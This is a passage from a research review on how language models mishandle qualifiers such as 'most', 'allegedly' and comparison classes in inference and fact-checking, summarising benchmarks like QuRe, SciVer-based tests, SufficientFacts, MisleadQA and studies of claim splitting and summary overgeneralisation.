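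| "Mail" after "few" against "mail" with no quantifier | Less likely after "few" | Better |
| "Mail" after "most" against "mail" with no quantifier | More likely after "most" | Worse |

On the second comparison, accuracy peaked at about 61% for the largest GPT-3 model, where chance is 50%. Gupta concluded that larger models are better at telling the two quantifiers apart but still not good at it, and that the inverse scaling affects "most" rather than "few".

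The objection to the original method is convincing. The new finding about "most" is less secure, because "Postmen carry mail" already describes postmen in general. Adding "most" gives a reader no clear reason to expect "mail" more strongly, so a model whose prediction doesn't change may still have understood the word. Next-word probabilities are also an awkward way to study truth, because hardly anybody would write some true sentences, such as "Few postmen carry oil."

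### Turning "most" into a percentage

"Few" and "most" are vague as well as easy to overlook. *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2023) studies what percentages people have in mind when they use such words. Its dataset, QuRe, contains 744 Wikipedia sentences in which annotators replaced a percentage with one of 15 quantifiers. One sentence originally described a neighbourhood as 75% White, 17% Asian, 4% Hispanic and 3% Black, and the QuRe version replaces "4%" with "few". A model has to infer from "few" a range that contains 4%.

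On average, "few" stood for about 7%, "some" for 22%, "most" for 69% and "all" for 89%. Annotators often chose different words for the same figure. Their agreement was 0.37, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

These averages describe how people use the words, not whether a given claim is true. If 52% of voters support a plan, "Most voters support the plan" is true under the standard definition, even though people typically use "most" for a much larger share. A model that rejected the claim because 52% isn't close to 69% would be wrong. The average for "all", however, suggests that people use the word even when there are exceptions, so a checker who always reads it strictly will sometimes refute a claim that the speaker meant loosely.

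The obvious way to get a percentage from an NLI model is to score how strongly "Some apples are red" entails "30% of apples are red", then repeat this for other percentages. Li and colleagues' method, PRESQUE, reverses the pair. It scores how strongly "30% of apples are red" entails "Some apples are red", and multiplies this by an estimate of how likely 30% was to begin with:

score for a percentage ∝ (how well it supports the quantifier) × (its prior probability)

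PRESQUE imitates a listener who works out which fact would have led a speaker to choose a particular word. For "Some kites are made of plastic", the direct method gave 80% to 100%, while PRESQUE gave 10% to 50%. On QuRe, overlap with the correct range rose from 21.7 with the direct method to 26.3 with PRESQUE on a 100-point scale, compared with 9.3 for random answers. The gain is fairly small, and most of the task remains unsolved.

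Combining quantifiers makes the task harder. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) describes a test with 900 stacked phrases, such as "most of most", where the correct answers come from multiplying typical QuRe percentages. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on single quantifiers got 16.4% right when answering directly in text. The model was small and the multiplication rule is only one convention, so this result shows little about how leading chatbots read ordinary sentences.

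### Hedges, comparisons and general statements

Unlike vague percentages, "allegedly" leaves no room for reasonable disagreement. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) tested language models on nine adverbs of uncertainty, including "allegedly", "probably" and "possibly". In one item, the premise is that some people were "allegedly inhabiting the home" and the hypothesis is that they were inhabiting it. The premise leaves this open, so the right answer is "neutral".

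Human annotators answered all 100 sampled items correctly. An early version of GPT-4 scored 70% on the adverbs, but a version from later in 2023 scored 38%. In 61% of cases, the later version answered that the hypothesis followed, as if the adverb weren't there.

Another part of the experiment comes even closer to isolating a dropped qualifier. If Crown Princess Mary of Denmark has given birth to a boy, then someone has given birth to a boy. The later GPT-4 got every item of this kind right. Basmov and colleagues then put phrases such as "I hope" and "I think" in front of the premise, which leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. In 97% of cases, GPT-4 still said that the hypothesis followed, while the human annotators never did.

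These results don't show GPT-4 correcting anyone. A model that ignores a hedge in the evidence treats a hope as proof and wrongly accepts the claim. It could make a false correction if the hedge were in the claim instead, for example by calling "The pipe probably burst overnight" false because a plumber had found another cause.

The earlier version of GPT-4 also favoured "neutral", while the later one favoured "entailment", so each scored higher on some items and lower on others. When the researchers had an early ChatGPT model reason step by step, its answers moved towards "neutral" whether or not that was right. A high score on items that share a correct answer can therefore reflect a model's tendency to give that answer.

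Models also miss the second half of a comparison. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka, 2025) tested GPT-4o and several Llama-based models on 4,304 Japanese problems. One type has the premise "Taro is heavier than Hanako" and the hypothesis "Taro is heavy". The hypothesis doesn't follow, since both people could be light, but models often said it did. The researchers suspect that the words shared by the two sentences misled the models. A model that makes this mistake could dispute "Taro is heavier than Hanako" on the grounds that Taro weighs only 50 kilograms.

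Accuracy improved for all three models that were first given a solved example of the same type. Some problems remained difficult, particularly ones that depend on features of Japanese with no English counterpart. For example, one Japanese way of saying that Taro is heavier than Hanako implies that Hanako is heavy too. GPT-4o got only 4.9% of these right even with an example, and 23.0% when it first had to write out the logical form of each sentence.

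Adjectives such as "fake" may be less of a problem for larger models. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) tests models on whether an adjective-noun combination still belongs to the noun's class. An answer counted as correct if it fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and by that measure accuracy rose with model size among the instruction-tuned models.

General statements with no quantifier raise the same problem as the face masks example. "Birds fly" supports the guess that a particular bird flies, but it doesn't prove it, and a penguin doesn't make the statement false. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, among 28 models, those that accepted such guesses also tended to treat them as proven. These models may have read "Birds fly" as "All birds fly", in which case they would probably correct anyone who said "Birds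 fly". The paper also offers another explanation, that the models didn't distinguish a reasonable guess from a proof. The results can't show which explanation is correct.

### Tall for whom?

A word like "tall" has a comparison class even when nobody states it. A man who is 1.90 metres tall is short for a professional basketball player, and replying that he is well above average height would not correct that claim. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains how a listener could choose the class. On hearing that a basketball player is tall, the listener considers when a speaker would say "tall" if the class were people in general and when a speaker would say it if the class were basketball players, then weighs the two readings by how plausible each class was beforehand. This is a theory of human listeners, not a finding about language models.

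Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model on the related word "strong". They gave it the rules of an imaginary tug-of-war game, in which average strength was 30 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 70 for professionals. The model then interpreted sentences such as "Jack is very strong for a beginner" by assigning probabilities to different minimum strengths. Thirty people answered the same questions with a slider.

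The model's answers resembled people's for 17 of the 18 sentences. It could even work out Jack's league from an indirect description such as "someone new to the game". This is good evidence that an older model could use a comparison class, though the prompt supplied the averages and the sentence named or hinted at the class. The standard for a match was also fairly lenient, because the researchers compared the model's probabilities with randomly shuffled versions of the same numbers. An answer could pass by placing most of its probability in roughly the right range.

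The same model did badly with "not strong" and "weak", which seem no harder to a person. A newer test, *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), found that one Claude Haiku model compressed the differences between words such as "slightly" and "somewhat" when it turned them into numbers. The test had no human comparison, so people may well compress these differences too.

### What reasoning models do better

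Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step before answering, handle quantifiers better in at least one respect. *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) compared two of them, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, with three models that lack this training, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2. The test covered English, Greek, Russian, Spanish, Italian and Catalan, with 40 human participants for each language.

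Each picture contained 100 black squares and white circles. Participants and models chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, or the equivalent words in another language. They also estimated the percentage of squares. The estimate shows whether a wrong answer came from misusing the word or misjudging the picture. A model that says "most" and estimates 70% has used the word correctly, even if the true share is 40%.

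The reasoning models estimated the percentages more accurately, and their choice of quantifiers came closer to the human order, from "a few" for small shares to "most" for large ones. The other models mixed up the order, except for Molmo 2 in English. Half of GPT-4o's uses of "most" were for shares between 40% and 70%, although "most" means more than 50%.

The reasoning models still associated different percentages with each word than people did. People most often used "most" for 91% to 100%, whereas the reasoning models most often used it for somewhere between 51% and 70%. For "many", the middle half of human answers ranged from 40% to 80%, but the middle half of the reasoning models' answers ranged only from 30% to 50%.

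A model that says "most" for 55% is using the word truthfully, if unusually. The lack of an "all" option may also have widened the difference between models and people, by encouraging people to choose "most" for nearly full pictures. GPT-4o's use of "most" for shares below half is more serious for fact-checking, because a checker that did the same would accept false claims.

Newer models no longer make some of the old errors. The later GPT-4 made no errors on the inferences from a named person to "someone", which none of the pre-GPT-4 models got right more than 53% of the time, and o4-mini puts quantifiers in a sensible order. The low scores on MED, GQNLI and the "allegedly" items come from models released between about 2018 and 2023. Current models would very probably do much better, so those scores shouldn't be used to describe today's chatbots. The evidence that models infer "heavy" from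 "heavier than Hanako" is more recent. It comes from experiments Mikami and colleagues ran in mid-2025, but they didn't test any reasoning models.

### Passing the test and still missing the qualifier

A model could get a perfect score on all these tests and still make the Kosciuszko error. An NLI item puts the narrow claim next to the broad one, and they differ only in the qualifier the model has to detect. In conversation, the user states only the narrow claim, and the model may substitute the broad one without comparing the two, particularly if it recalls a striking fact such as the height of Mawson Peak. If asked afterwards, it could still answer correctly that being highest on the mainland doesn't entail being highest in Australia.

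GPT-4 had mastered the inference, but adding "I hope" in front made it get almost every item wrong. Competence can therefore fail to carry over even when the task changes by only a short phrase. Checking a claim adds far more, including evidence that may be long, only partly relevant or about a different place.

Another limitation is that MED's labels don't separate "contradicted" from "left open". The three-label tests do, but they measure whether a model can tell what follows from a sentence, not whether it can judge if a person's claim is true. A fact-checking test has to give the model a qualified claim, evidence that contradicts the claim only if the qualifier is dropped, and a choice of verdicts.

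## Testing whether fact-checking models read the whole claim

A fact-checking dataset can't show whether a model reads whole claims if every false claim in it is wrong in an obvious place. Researchers usually make a false claim by changing a number, a name or the direction of a trend in a true one. For example, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SciVer*, had computer scientists write true claims about charts and tables in recent papers, then insert errors that the evidence contradicts. A model could catch many such errors by checking only the most prominent part of each claim.

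Liu and colleagues turned this worry into a formal argument. They treat a claim as a list of conditions and call the one that the evidence addresses most directly the salient condition. It is usually the claim's main subject and predicate, and a single sentence, table cell or point on a chart is enough to check it. They then compare two procedures:

full checking: accept if the evidence supports every condition; otherwise reject

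salient-condition checking: accept if the evidence supports the salient condition; otherwise reject

Both procedures reject a false claim whose only error is in its salient condition, and both accept a true claim that the evidence fully supports. If a dataset contains only these kinds of claim, a high score doesn't show which procedure a model follows. But when the evidence supports the salient condition and contradicts another one, full checking rejects the claim and salient-condition checking accepts it.

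By definition, this shortcut can make a model accept a false claim but not dispute a true one. The salient condition is one of the conditions on the list, so a claim that passes the full check also passes the partial one. The Kosciuszko error doesn't fit this pattern because a model can't skip "on the mainland" without changing the other conditions. Dropping the phrase produces a stronger claim, which is false because Mawson Peak is higher.

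### False claims with the error in a less obvious place

To separate the two procedures, Liu and colleagues started with about 200 true and 200 ordinary false claims from each of three datasets: NLI4CT, on reports of breast cancer trials; SCITAB, on tables from computer science papers; and the part of SciVer that needs only one chart. They used GPT-5-mini to write harder false claims. For each true claim, the model listed five facts stated directly in the source, three statements that each combined at least two of the facts, and three conclusions that each combined at least two of the statements. It then altered one statement or conclusion and wrote a false claim based on the altered version, leaving the five facts unchanged.

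One trial was open only to Japanese women with a certain type of breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 centimetres. The harder false claim states the disease and tumour size correctly but adds that women can enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". A model that checks only the disease and the size will accept it. The qualifier it misses, "only Japanese women", is in the evidence and not in the claim, the reverse of the Kosciuszko case.

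The labels need some caution. A single researcher checked all the generated claims and kept 583 of 685, discarding mostly ambiguous ones. At least one published example still looks doubtful. Its source table compares a method called TVmax with alternatives in three settings, and the altered conclusion is that TVmax is consistently the most accurate in all three. TVmax has the best overall score in two settings, but the table has no TVmax result for the third, so the conclusion is unproven rather than contradicted. The team's closed-world rule treats that as a reason to reject it, but a model that accepted it would be making a small mistake.

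The team instructed GPT-5-mini to write claims that a reader could refute only by combining several pieces of evidence, but the line about Japanese women refutes the trial claim by itself. Some of the harder claims therefore test whether a model notices a condition, while others require it to combine evidence.

### Results for eight models

Each cell in the table gives the percentages of correct verdicts for true claims, ordinary false claims and harder false claims, in that order.

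| Model | Clinical trials (NLI4CT) | Tables (SCITAB) | Charts (SciVer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 / 94.1 / 88.7 | 75.5 / 93.0 / 91.0 | 55.9 / 92.5 / 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7 / 91.1 / 84.7 | 79.0 / 92.0 / 82.5 | 78.4 / 84.5 / 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 / 91.1 / 76.8 | 84.0 / 88.0 / 77.0 | 78.9 / 87.8 / 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 / 85.1 / 73.4 | 58.5 / 81.0 / 67.0 | 66.7 / 59.2 / 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1 / 86.6 / 73.9 | 87.0 / 89.0 / 74.0 | 75.6 / 87.3 / 60.6 |
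| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2 / 91.6 / 82.3 | 66.5 / 91.5 / 83.5 | 65.3 / 90.6 / 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 / 91.6 / 86.2 | 75.0 / 92.5 / 89.5 | 52.6 / 94.8 / 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.2 / 91.1 / 84.7 | 65.5 / 90.5 / 87.5 | 52.6 / 91.1 / 85.9 |

Every model accepted more of the harder false claims than of the ordinary ones in all three datasets. The largest gap was 26.7 percentage points, for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts. The smallest gaps, two or three points on tables, could each be due to chance with samples of this size.

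Liu and colleagues conclude that salient-condition checking is the models' default procedure, but their results don't support a claim that strong. A model that strictly followed the procedure would accept every harder false claim, but all eight models rejected more than half of them, and GPT-5.4 rejected about nine in ten. The models evidently miss the less prominent condition only some of the time.

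A drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that a model skipped part of a claim, since the new claims might be harder to judge. The team found that models accepted true claims with this more complex structure more often than ordinary true claims, so something about the structure seems to make models more likely to accept a claim, whether or not it is true. Length probably isn't the cause, because accuracy barely changed when the researchers rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each dataset in longer and more formal language.

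The team also tested open-weight Qwen3 models of several sizes. Larger models did better, though the gap remained. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims about clinical trials and 73.4% of the harder ones. On tables, its gap was eight points when the researchers turned off random variation in its answers, compared with 59.5 points for the smallest model.

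The first figure in each cell matters more for false corrections. On average, the eight models wrongly rejected 20% of true claims for trials, 26% for tables and 34% for charts. They wrongly accepted about 19% of the harder false claims for trials and tables, and 27% for charts. Rejecting true claims was therefore the more common error, even on a test designed to expose false acceptance. The contrast was sharpest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on charts, where it correctly judged 94.8% of ordinary false claims but only 52.6% of true ones.

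Under the team's definitions, salient-condition checking accepts true claims, so skipped conditions can't explain these rejections. The team prefers the explanation that models reject claims when support is hard to find, and one of the true chart claims shows how this could work. The claim is that one system scores approximately 0.37 at a certain noise level, about 0.15 above another system, and a model has to estimate both values by eye from the chart. People can do this sort of task, at least on a small sample. Wang and colleagues had two experts judge ten claims from the part of SciVer that tests direct reading, and the experts got all of them right.

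A model can also reject a true claim without missing a qualifier, because the evidence expresses the same fact differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give the example of "Water boils at 100C", paired with a document that gives the boiling point as 212F. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised fact-checking model, failed to connect the two units of temperature and answered that the document doesn't support the claim.

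### Finding the facts and combining them

A model might accept a harder false claim because it misses the relevant fact or because it fails to infer what follows from that fact. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the models the original source along with increasing amounts of GPT-5-mini's analysis.

| Material added to the source | Effect on rejecting harder false claims |
|---|---|
| The five separate facts | No consistent improvement |
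| The facts and the statements that connect them | Some improvement |
| The facts, the connecting statements and the conclusions | Nearly perfect on trials and tables; no better than the source alone on charts |

The researchers infer that models can find the facts but can't combine them. The last row is weak evidence for this, because the added conclusions include the correct version of whatever the false claim distorts, so the model only has to compare the two. The first two rows are more informative, because explaining how the facts fit together helped the models and just pointing them out didn't.

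This diagnosis doesn't fit well with the idea of a shortcut, because a model that can't combine two facts would fail even if it didn't skip any conditions. The diagnosis also has little bearing on the Kosciuszko error, where the model has no facts to combine and only has to identify that Heard Island isn't on the mainland.

The team also checked whether the models' written reasoning about clinical trials skipped conditions. Another language model scored the reasoning from 0 to 100 for how thoroughly it checked the claim. When models correctly rejected a harder false claim, their reasoning scored 91 to 92 on average, compared with 64 to 71 when they wrongly accepted one. However, the scoring guide assigns low marks to a model that "notes gaps but accepts", so wrong acceptances would tend to score badly however carefully the model had read the claim. The scores also agreed only moderately with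 a human annotator's, with a rank correlation of about 0.47 on 50 samples.

### What stricter instructions changed

If models merely skip parts of a claim, telling them to check every part should help. Liu and colleagues tried five prompts on Gemini 3.0 Flash. The baseline asked it to decide whether the evidence supported the claim. A lenient prompt told it not to reject a claim just because evidence was missing, and a strict one told it to reject a claim if any part was unsupported or contradicted. The last two prompts repeated the lenient and strict rules but told the model to split the claim into parts first.

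Stricter prompts led Gemini to reject more of the harder false claims, but also more of the true ones. The five results formed a smooth curve on a plot of true claims accepted against false claims accepted. Even the strictest prompt didn't make Gemini as accurate on harder false claims as it was on ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without any special instruction, fell near the strict end of the same curve. So its better record on harder false claims seems to come mostly from rejecting claims more readily, which also leads it to reject more true ones.

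Gemini was most permissive when it had to split the claim into parts and reject it only if the evidence contradicted one of them. Each harder false claim was designed to include a part that the evidence contradicts. If the model had only been skipping that part, listing every part should have helped it catch more of these claims, but it didn't under this lenient rule. Either the model still missed the contradictions, or some of the claims, like the one about TVmax, go beyond the evidence without contradicting it.

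A side experiment on a different task shows a similar trade-off. GPT-4o-mini answered 198 graduate-level science questions and then checked its own answers. With the strict instruction, it identified the mistake in 24 of its 129 wrong answers, up from 19, but it also rejected 30 of its 69 right answers, up from 26. These differences are small enough to be chance. Training did no better than prompting, since an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on examples of the harder kind became more inclined to reject claims in general and didn't reason better about them.

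If conversation works like this task, a developer who tells a chatbot to scrutinise every part of what users say may therefore get more false corrections. Results on the same benchmark can also vary considerably with the wording of the prompt. In the original SciVer prompt, Wang and colleagues told models to be "skeptical and cautious" and to treat any ambiguity as a reason to reject.

### Deleting a modifier from the evidence

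An older experiment, *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022), changed the evidence instead of the claim, which makes it easier to see which words a model relies on. It deleted single modifiers, phrases, clauses or whole sentences from evidence that had been sufficient to judge a claim. For example, one claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. If the remaining evidence shows only that he revised it, the model should switch from "supported" to "not enough information". A model that still answers "supported" has missed the word "heavily" in the claim.

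The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three small systems from 2018 and 2019. They had judged every claim correctly before the deletions. Human annotators decided whether the shortened evidence was still sufficient, and the resulting dataset is called SufficientFacts.

Accuracy depended on the type of text removed. When an adverbial modifier such as "heavily" was removed, the models recognised only 21% of the time that something necessary was missing. Subordinate clauses were the next hardest. Dates were the easiest, at 63%, followed by numbers. A checker of this kind would be much more likely to notice a missing year than a missing "mostly" or "reportedly".

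In 1,000 cases where all three models considered the shortened evidence sufficient, annotators disagreed with them 430 times. In another 1,000 where all three considered it insufficient, annotators agreed 972 times. The researchers chose the cases according to how the models answered, so these figures don't measure how often the error occurs in normal use. ALBERT was the best of the three at recognising insufficient evidence but the worst at recognising when evidence was still sufficient.

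Training on examples with deleted evidence raised BERT's score from 58 to 75 out of 100 on the part of SufficientFacts drawn from HoVer, a dataset whose claims require several pieces of evidence. It also slightly improved BERT's accuracy on ordinary claims. The models tested were small and trained for a single task, so the result is mostly of historical interest, but it shows that reducing one of the two errors doesn't always increase the other.

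The experiment doesn't measure false corrections. Some of the original verdicts were "refuted", so a model that ignored a deletion could keep refuting a claim without adequate grounds. But those claims were false to begin with, and the published accuracy figures don't separate them from the true ones.

### True passages about a different case

The Mawson Peak reply relies on a fact about a place the claim doesn't cover. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such facts mislead models, using 959 multiple-choice questions. One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. The researchers prepared three passages for it. The first gives the correct figure, the second correctly states that the wage was $5.15 on 1 January 1998, and the third falsely gives $5.15 for 1997. In other questions, the true but irrelevant passage is about a different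 place or a different thing with the same name.

Six open-weight models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters answered the questions. The main analysis covers the questions that each model answered correctly without a passage (388 to 512 per model). When a model was then given only the true passage about a different case, it switched to that passage's answer 29.3% of the time. With the false passage, it switched 75.4% of the time. When it was given the correct passage alongside the true but irrelevant one, it chose the wrong answer in fewer than 1% of cases.

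This comes closer to the Kosciuszko error than anything in the claim-checking datasets, because the models gave up a right answer in response to a true fact about something else. But the 29.3% overstates how often they gave up an answer they knew, because a model can guess right on a question with five options. When the researchers took a subset of 200 questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders, the switching rate fell to 17.6%, or 9.5% without OLMo 2, which was unusually easy to mislead. The prompt also didn't explain what the passage was for, so a model might have assumed that the questioner wanted an answer based on it.

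In many of the switches, the model seems to have missed the mismatch. In a separate request, the models had to classify each passage as relevant or irrelevant to the question, and they identified only 62.4% of the irrelevant ones, even though every passage stated its date, place or subject. Detecting the mismatch helped, but models still chose the passage's answer for 20.3% of the questions where they had correctly classified the passage as irrelevant. This resembles GPT-4's failure on "I hope" sentences, where the model could make an inference in one setting but not in another.

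Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to choose "insufficient information", cut the switching rate from 29.3% to 15.1%. This was mostly because they declined to answer more often, 77.9% of the time instead of 12.2%. Declining was the right response because the instruction also told them not to rely on outside knowledge. But when the models had only the correct passage, their accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, so they had also become too cautious about evidence that did apply.

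None of the questions contains a user's statement, so a wrong answer isn't a false correction. A model would make a false correction if someone said that Nebraska's minimum wage was $4.25 at the start of 1997 and it replied that the wage was really $5.15. The six models are also fairly small, and the researchers turned off the step-by-step reasoning mode in the ones that had it.

### Adding and removing limits in the claim itself

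MisleadQA's main set has no passages about a different group of people, such as children when the question concerns adults. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, included that kind of shift in a test that comes closer to comparing a claim with and without its qualifier. They took sentences that the evidence supported and made one small change to each so that it claimed too much. For example, "may improve performance in this basin" could become "may improve performance in all basins". Three people reviewed the pairs without knowing which version was edited, and 246 edits remained after the review.

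Seven language models rated whether each sentence went beyond its evidence. The researchers converted each model's ratings into verdicts, using a cut-off that kept the verdict the same on at least 90% of harmless edits, such as changes to format or word order. Without this requirement, a model whose verdicts changed at random would look sensitive to qualifiers.

| Change to the claim | Verdicts that changed |
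|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring subject area | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| Single observation restated as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | 21.0% |

All these changes should have altered the verdict, but on average only about a third did. Of the harmless edits, 5.5% altered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive to the changes that mattered, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 9.3%. Most of the seven models are small or inexpensive, so stronger ones may do better.

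These results are among the clearest signs that models overlook qualifiers in the claim itself, but they don't show which error follows. A model that gives both versions the same verdict may have approved both, and so accepted an overstated claim, or objected to both, and so wrongly faulted a properly qualified one. Chen and colleagues' figures combine the two errors.

Hedges had the least effect in that test and seem to have had limited effect in an earlier one too. In *On Fact and Frequency*, Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) took claims about climate change that three models had correctly labelled false and reworded each to express uncertainty in six ways, for example with "may", with "if" or as a question. The models were a version of GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2. About a quarter of the reworded claims no longer got the label "false". The share was roughly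 half for wordings such as "it is believed that".

A model that changed its verdict may have been responding to the new wording rather than accepting misinformation. The researchers take no position on the right label for the reworded claims, but they point out that "Some people believe the earth is flat" is a true statement about what people believe. On this reading, the models that kept the verdict "false" failed to account for the new wording and, at least for statements about belief, wrongly disputed a true claim.

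That is the only result here that could directly show models making false corrections because they ignored qualifiers, and whether it does depends on how literally the sentences are read. People often say "it is believed that" to pass on a claim without taking responsibility for it, so a fact-checker who answers the underlying claim may have understood them correctly. The study also included no claims that were true before the rewording, so it can't show whether models dispute a cautious statement such as "Sea levels will probably keep rising".

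## How qualifiers are lost when a claim is restated or split

Many fact-checking systems reword a claim before they check it. If the rewording drops a qualifier, the model that gives the verdict may never receive the qualifier. It can then wrongly correct a true claim, even if it judges the reworded version correctly.

### One claim in a fact-checking pipeline

Suppose someone writes a paragraph about the world in 2020 that includes the sentence "Bangladesh was the most densely populated country among those with over 50 million people." This is true. Singapore and Monaco are much denser, but Singapore has only about six million people and Monaco fewer than 50,000.

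The claim compares only countries with over 50 million people (its comparison class) and applies to a year given elsewhere in the paragraph. It also has a denominator, because density is the number of people per square kilometre. An automated system typically extracts the claim from the text, splits it into smaller statements (claim decomposition), searches for evidence on each one and gives a verdict. The table uses invented outputs to show what could be lost at each stage.

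| Stage | Possible output | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The sentence without the rest of the paragraph | The year |
| Splitting | "Bangladesh was the most densely populated country" and "Bangladesh had over 50 million people" | The comparison class |
| Search query | "Countries with the most people" | The denominator and the comparison class |
| Evidence | Today's ranking of all countries by density | The year and the comparison class |
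| Verdict | "Refuted, because Singapore is denser" | The comparison class |

Losing the year does no harm here, because Bangladesh has held this position for decades. Losing the denominator would lead the model to cite India and China as counterexamples, since they have far more people. Losing the comparison class repeats the Kosciuszko error, and this can happen even at the last stage, if the model has the full claim but ignores part of it.

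The split in the second row produces one false statement and one true one, which the system then has to combine. Under the simplest rule, it accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part, so it rejects this one. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, use a softer rule. Their checker gives each part a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the system takes the harmonic mean of the *n* scores:

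combined score = n ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

The system accepts the claim if the combined score is above 0.5. If the false part about Bangladesh scored 0.05 and the true part 0.98, the combined score would be about 0.10. The claim would need 19 parts scoring 0.98 to be accepted despite the false one.

Splitting works well when a sentence makes two separate claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about two events in Albert Einstein's career, the publication of special relativity in 1905 and the Nobel Prize in 1921. Each claim follows from the original sentence. But "among those with over 50 million people" limits which countries Bangladesh is being compared with, so removing it leaves a stronger claim than the speaker made.

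A safe split of a claim must meet two conditions. The original claim must entail every part, or the system may reject a true claim. The parts together must also entail the original, or the system may accept a false one. For example, "Some even numbers greater than 2 are prime" is false, but a system could split it into "Some even numbers are prime" and "Some even numbers are greater than 2", which are both true.

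Some systems check their own splits, but these checks may miss lost qualifiers. In the Einstein example, the second half begins with "He", so *CREDENCE* flags the missing name and restores it. A check for missing names would not flag "Bangladesh was the most densely populated country", because it names its subject.

### Summaries that broaden what they summarise

A model can also broaden a claim without splitting it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. Of these, 4,300 covered abstracts, from a pool of 100 in general science journals and 100 in medical journals, and 600 covered full clinical articles. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek, and they tested the newest ones in March 2025.

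They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantifier, reported a result in the present tense or recommended an action. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease, leaving out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

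For full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 6.72 times as high in a model's summary as in the article itself (95% confidence interval 4.22 to 10.71), and 4.85 times as high as in summaries of the same articles that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch (3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries didn't differ measurably from the articles. These ratios compare odds rather than rates, so if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, a ratio of 4.85 would put the models' summaries at about 76%.

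Only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were tested on full articles. On abstracts, the combined odds for all ten models were about twice those for the originals, with large differences between models. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee also told models not to introduce any inaccuracies. This nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts led to a summary with a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts contained one.

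| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower when the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was set to 0 rather than 0.7.

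These figures overstate how often models dropped a qualifier, because they include summaries that only changed the tense. For example, one abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not" lead to significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and a summary with "does not" counted as broader. Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the original text and didn't assess whether the broader conclusions were justified.

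The models are also old by now. The closest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), included ChatGPT-5, but it compared how people and models rated scientific conclusions rather than repeating the summary test. The models rated conclusions, including ones without quantifiers, more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred wording without quantifiers for reporting science, while people disliked it. This fits the earlier finding and might help explain it, but it doesn't show how often the models of late 2026 broaden a summary.

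None of this research involved a model disputing what a user said, so its bearing on false corrections is an inference. If a model restates a user's claim as loosely as LLaMA restated the dulaglutide result, it will look for counterexamples to something the user didn't say. The evidence can lose its qualifiers too. A model that retains only that dulaglutide is effective might dispute a user's true statement that some lower dose didn't work.

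### The conflict between splitting and keeping context

Splitting a long answer into separate claims can help a checker catch one false statement among a dozen true ones, which it might miss if it judged the answer as a whole. But Hu and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the checker. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims.

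| Claims | Checker | Whole claim | After splitting with FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from Wikipedia (WICE) | AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia (WICE) | MiniCheck-7B | 80.0% | 71.1% |
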